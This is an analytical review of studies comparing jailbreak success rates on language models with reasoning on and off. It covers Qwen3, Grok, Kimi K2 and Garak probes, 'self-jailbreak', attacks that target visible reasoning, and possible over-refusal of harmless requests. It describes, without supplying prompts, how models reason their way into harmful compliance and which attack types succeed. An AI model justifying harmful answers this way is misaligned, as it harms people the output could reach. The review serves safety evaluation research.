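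The single-prompt result measures the effect of reasoning more cleanly. A multi-turn attacker responds to the model's replies, so Grok faced different messages in the two settings. The single prompts were the same in both, and the 10-point fall has a margin of error of about 3 points if the prompts were independent. But Conley and Chang took the verdicts from an existing Cisco dataset, and they don't report how much of the judging was automated, the temperature, or the reasoning budget.

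### How a model can reason its way into complying

Reasoning can also lead a model to justify answering a request it has identified as harmful. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this "self-jailbreak" in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*. They divided each model's reasoning into identifying the risk, analyzing it and choosing a response, and used a language model to check whether the reasoning had identified the harm. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analyzed, the reasoning identified the request as harmful and then justified answering it. For DeepSeek-R1 the share was 93.7%.

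In more than 55% of self-jailbreaks, the model's justification was that adding a warning would make the answer acceptable. In most of the others, it was that the user probably had an innocent purpose, such as education.

This describes how reasoning models fail, but it doesn't show that reasoning causes the failures. If a model's reasoning includes a warning about nearly every harmful request, most of its unsafe answers will follow such a warning even if the reasoning has no effect. A model without reasoning can also attach a warning to a harmful answer. Running the same prompts with reasoning switched off would test whether reasoning causes the failures.

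Mao and colleagues did this with three sizes of Qwen3, on 2,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a public set of jailbreak prompts. Llama-Guard-3-8B judged the answers. (The "8B" in a model's name means that it has 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it.)

| Model | Harmful answers, thinking off | Harmful answers, thinking on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35.4% | 41.4% | 6.0 points |
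| Qwen3-14B | 32.3% | 35.6% | 3.3 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.9% | 41.5% | 10.6 points |

The paper gives no intervals for these rates. If the prompts were independent, an unpaired comparison would give each difference a margin of error of about 3 points. On that basis, the results for the 8B and 32B models are well beyond chance, while the 14B result only just reaches significance (*p* ≈ 0.03) and wouldn't survive a correction for three comparisons. Per-prompt results would allow a paired test, which would probably be more precise.

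Mao and colleagues don't give the sampling settings for this comparison. In their main experiments, which ran each prompt once at a temperature of 0.7, Qwen3-32B had an attack success rate of 35.2% on 250 WildJailbreak prompts, 6 points lower than the 41.5% in the table. The smaller set has a margin of error of about 6 points, so chance could explain the difference, but the difference is as large as the effect of thinking on the 8B model.

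### The Cost of Thinking

Yang (2026), in *The Cost of Thinking*, reached the same conclusion with a wider range of attacks. Yang ran four published attack methods on four small Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 8B, using harmful requests from HarmBench and the older AdvBench. Against Qwen3-8B, an attack that automatically evolves its prompts succeeded on 40.2% of the 520 AdvBench requests with thinking on, up from 22.9% with thinking off.

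Some of the data look wrong. The results for that attack are almost identical on AdvBench and HarmBench for all four models, in both settings. One of the repeated figures, 82.9%, is possible with AdvBench's 520 requests but not with the 400 HarmBench requests that Yang reports using, since 331 successes would be 82.8% and 332 would be 83.0%. Yang therefore probably copied the AdvBench results into the HarmBench table. The other HarmBench results for these models are all multiples of half a point, which suggests 200 requests rather than 400.

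Without the four repeated comparisons, thinking raised the attack success rate in 25 of 28 cases, lowered it in two and made no difference in one. The 28 comparisons aren't independent, because they reuse the same models and requests, but the pattern is hard to dismiss.

A bigger problem is that the judges seem to have read each model's reasoning as well as its answer. The judges were three language models, all three of which had to agree that a response was harmful, and Yang checked this rule against 1,440 human labels. But their instructions include an example response with its reasoning attached. With thinking on, a model could therefore fail because of harmful details that appear only in its reasoning.

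Yang also tested commercial models by reusing attacks that had succeeded on the open ones. Two of these models, Qwen-Plus and ByteDance's Doubao, let the user switch thinking on and off. Thinking raised the attack success rate in 12 of 16 comparisons and lowered it in two. The choice of attacks may have biased this result, because more of them had succeeded on the open models with thinking on than with it off.

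One attack succeeded on 3.1% of AdvBench requests against a small Qwen2.5 model and on 86.2% against a DeepSeek reasoning model of the same size. This is the paper's most dramatic comparison, but it is the least useful for judging the effect of switching reasoning on, because the two models were trained differently and the reasoning model's extra training could have weakened its refusals.

Yang offers two further clues from the text of the responses, though both are weaker than they look. About 80% of harmful responses contained a phrase from a list of refusal language, which Yang takes as a sign that the models recognized the requests as harmful. But the list includes "never" and "is not", which appear in almost any long text. Harmful responses also came with longer reasoning. This could mean that long reasoning leads to harm, or that models reason for longer when they comply because they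 are planning the answer.

Gao and colleagues found the opposite when they compared whole models. Models with longer and more complex responses tended to give less risky answers. Both findings can be true, because a single model may write more when it complies than when it refuses, while more careful models may write more overall. Neither comparison tests whether a larger reasoning budget would make a given model safer. To find out, a developer would need to run the same prompts on that model at several budgets.

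### Attacks on the reasoning itself

Reasoning also gives attackers something new to target. Young cites 2025 research in which an attack on visible reasoning cut refusal rates from 98% to below 2%. Mao and colleagues cite another attack that makes models skip their reasoning. A fixed suite of older jailbreaks contains neither kind of attack, so it could show that reasoning improves security while missing the weaknesses that reasoning adds.

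Young's attacker used only general strategies, and Young warns that the benefit of reasoning may not hold against attacks that target the reasoning itself. Testers can check this by adding such attacks to the suite and reporting their results separately. These attacks don't make sense with reasoning off, so a paired comparison should use only attacks that can run in both settings.

### Results that change direction

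Gao and colleagues also tested Qwen3 with thinking on and off, using 1,128 harmful requests spread evenly across six subjects and three levels of severity. They used a language model to rate the risk in each answer and how practical it would be to carry out, and a list of phrases to identify explicit refusals.

Thinking made the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, less safe. It made medium-sized models safer, with less risky answers and more refusals, but increased the risk again in the largest model, Qwen3-235B. Gao and colleagues attribute this increase to an "always-help" tendency, in which a capable model treats a harmful request as a legitimate problem and works out a useful answer.

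The idea that thinking stops helping above a certain size rests on that one large model, which also differs from most of the others in using only part of its network for each word. Another model with that design, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was the safest of all 19 with thinking on. Gao and colleagues plot the on/off comparison but give no rates or intervals, so readers can't tell how large the reversals are.

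The result for medium-sized models is harder to reconcile with the WildJailbreak test, in which thinking made the 8B, 14B and 32B versions of Qwen3 less safe. The most likely explanation is the difference in prompts. WildJailbreak disguises its harmful requests, while Gao and colleagues mostly collected requests whose harm is easier to see. Reasoning might help a model reject an obviously harmful request but lead it to take a disguise seriously. Model size can't explain the disagreement if both teams tested the same models. The choice between measuring severity and counting harmful answers can't explain it either, because Gao and colleagues found both more refusals and less risk with thinking on.

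Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (*Weakest Link in the Chain*, 2025) found a similar split. They compared three reasoning models with three related non-reasoning models, using 35 probes (groups of attack prompts) from the Garak scanner. They sampled each prompt three times and scored the responses with Garak's own judges. Overall, attacks succeeded 42.51% of the time against the reasoning models and 45.53% against the others.

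| Type of attack | Probes | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search for jailbreaks | 1 | 30.8% | 63.0% |
| Text added to a harmful request | 1 | 7.7% | 29.9% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 17 | 37.6% | 41.5% |
| Terminal control codes | 2 | 49.4% | 53.2% |
| Prompt injection | 6 | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| Requests for malware | 4 | 84.4% | 65.5% |
| Malicious web scripts | 4 | 33.1% | 4.4% |

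The reasoning models did better on openly malicious requests, such as those for malware, and worse on disguised ones. Their small overall advantage also depends on tests that aren't jailbreaks. The average attack success rate on just the 19 probes in the first three rows is about 36% without reasoning and 42% with it.

This comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models in each pair also differ in other ways. The Qwen pair sets a coding model against a general reasoning model. In the Llama pair, the reasoning version is Nvidia's 49-billion-parameter model, while Meta's original has 70 billion parameters. The direction of the effect also varied between pairs. In the automated search, the success rate rose from 3.7% to 81.5% for DeepSeek but fell from 48.1% to 25.9% for Llama. These percentages are consistent with a sample of just 27 outputs per model, probably three for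 each of nine prompts.

Tests by the major developers also show that reasoning can make the same model more secure in one setting and less secure in another. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, Claude did better without reasoning in one jailbreak scenario, and grader errors distorted the results of another scenario. In Anthropic's later prompt-injection tests, reasoning made Claude Opus 4.8 more secure in coding but less secure in a browser.

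### What could explain the disagreement

| Comparison | Same model? | Test | Judge | ASR without reasoning | ASR with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (Young) | No | 100 requests, multi-turn | DeepSeek V3.1 | 97% | 42% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (Conley and Chang) | Yes | About 466 multi-turn attacks | Not described | 88.3% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (Conley and Chang) | Yes | 2,006 single prompts | Not described | 34.2% | 24.0% |
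| Qwen3-32B (Mao and colleagues) | Yes | 2,000 single prompts | Llama-Guard-3-8B | 30.9% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-8B (Yang) | Yes | 520 requests, evolved prompts | Three models, unanimous | 22.9% | 40.2% |
| Three pairs (Krishna and colleagues) | No | 35 probes, including prompt injection | Garak's judges | 45.5% | 42.5% |

Sample size explains little of this. The Grok and Qwen3 differences in the table are in opposite directions, and each is several times its likely margin of error. Chance better explains some smaller results, such as the 3-point rise for Qwen3-14B and the 3-point overall gap between the reasoning and non-reasoning models in the Garak test.

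Leaving out comparisons between different models doesn't resolve the conflict in the results either. It removes the largest benefit, for Kimi K2, and the largest harm, for the DeepSeek reasoning models in *The Cost of Thinking*. In the remaining tests, Grok improves with reasoning, while most of the small Qwen3 models get worse.

Judge errors could account for more of the gap between thinking on and off. Suppose a third of the WildJailbreak attacks truly succeeded in both settings. Llama-Guard would then have to flag harmless answers about 9 percentage points more often with thinking on to create the 6-point gap for Qwen3-8B, and about 16 points more often to create the gap for Qwen3-32B. Such errors are possible because answers full of warnings are hard to classify, and thinking may produce more of these answers. Mao and colleagues checked their safety verdicts against two human experts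 and found correlations of 0.87 and 0.89, but they didn't report the check separately for the two settings. Labelling 200 answers from each setting by hand would give a much better estimate of the judge's contribution.

The effect of reasoning depends on the type of attack. In Yang's AdvBench tests of Qwen3-1.7B, turning thinking on raised the success rate of one attack from 5.6% to 33.3%. It lowered the success rate of another, which shows the model an example of a compliant answer, from 75.6% to 55.2%. The model, requests and judges were the same, so a suite's mix of attacks can determine whether reasoning appears to help. The average success rate of the two attacks rose only from about 41% to 44%, which hides both effects.

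But no simple rule about attack types fits all the results. The Qwen3 and Garak results fit the idea that reasoning helps models resist open requests but makes them more vulnerable to disguised ones. Grok and Kimi K2 are exceptions, since multi-turn attacks rely heavily on disguise but succeeded far less often against these models with reasoning.

### What the model has learned to do while reasoning

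The best evidence that training matters comes from changing how a model reasons while leaving reasoning on. Mao and colleagues had each Qwen3 model rewrite the unsafe parts of its own reasoning, then trained it on the corrected versions. Qwen3-32B's attack success rate on the 250 WildJailbreak prompts fell from 35.2% to 3.2%, while its average score on four maths, science and coding tests fell only from 85.8% to 84.9%. The 32-point drop in attack success is three times the effect of turning thinking on in the original model.

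Safety training that includes reasoning doesn't always work this well. SafeChain, an earlier method that trains models on reasoning followed by safe answers, reduced the same model's rate only to 28.4%. Training details can also make a large difference. In a variant for Qwen3-8B, Mao and colleagues kept the original unsafe reasoning and added a self-check at the end. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 8.0% when they trained the model only on the self-check and final answer, but 22.4% when they also trained it to reproduce the unsafe reasoning.

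Yang changed the reasoning without any training, by starting it with a statement that the model would check whether the request was safe and refuse if it wasn't. Against Qwen3-8B, this reduced the success rate of the evolved prompts on AdvBench from 40.2% to zero. The rate with thinking off was 22.9%, so thinking made the model less secure without the statement and more secure with it. An ordinary instruction in the prompt to give a safe answer reduced the rate only to 21.5%. The statement did not help the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, against which the same attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

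These experiments make it plausible that reasoning helped Grok because xAI had trained it to use its reasoning to refuse, and that Qwen3 had learned less of this. Nobody has shown that, because neither Cisco's test nor the Qwen3 studies examined how the developers had trained their models. Mao and colleagues also didn't report results for their retrained models with thinking off, and Yang didn't run a matching safety check with thinking off. The experiments therefore show that better reasoning makes a reasoning model safer, but not whether that model is safer than it would be without reasoning.

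A developer could test whether training determines if reasoning makes jailbreaks harder or easier. They would train two copies of one model, one with safety reasoning and one without, and measure each copy's attack success rate with reasoning on and off. If training does determine the effect, reasoning should lower the rate in the first copy and raise it or leave it unchanged in the second.

### Whether the model also refuses more harmless requests

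A model that refuses more requests of every kind will look more secure on all of these tests. None of the comparisons above includes how often the model refused harmless requests with reasoning on and off. Reasoning could have helped Grok recognize attacks, or it could have made the model more likely to refuse requests in general.

The same doubt applies to the repairs. A model that starts every answer by checking for a reason to refuse may find one in a harmless question about medicine or computer security. Mao and colleagues showed that their retrained models could still do maths and write code, but those tests contain nothing that a cautious model would refuse. Testing harmless requests in the same disguises as the jailbreaks, in both settings, would show whether reasoning had made the model better at telling harmless requests from jailbreaks.
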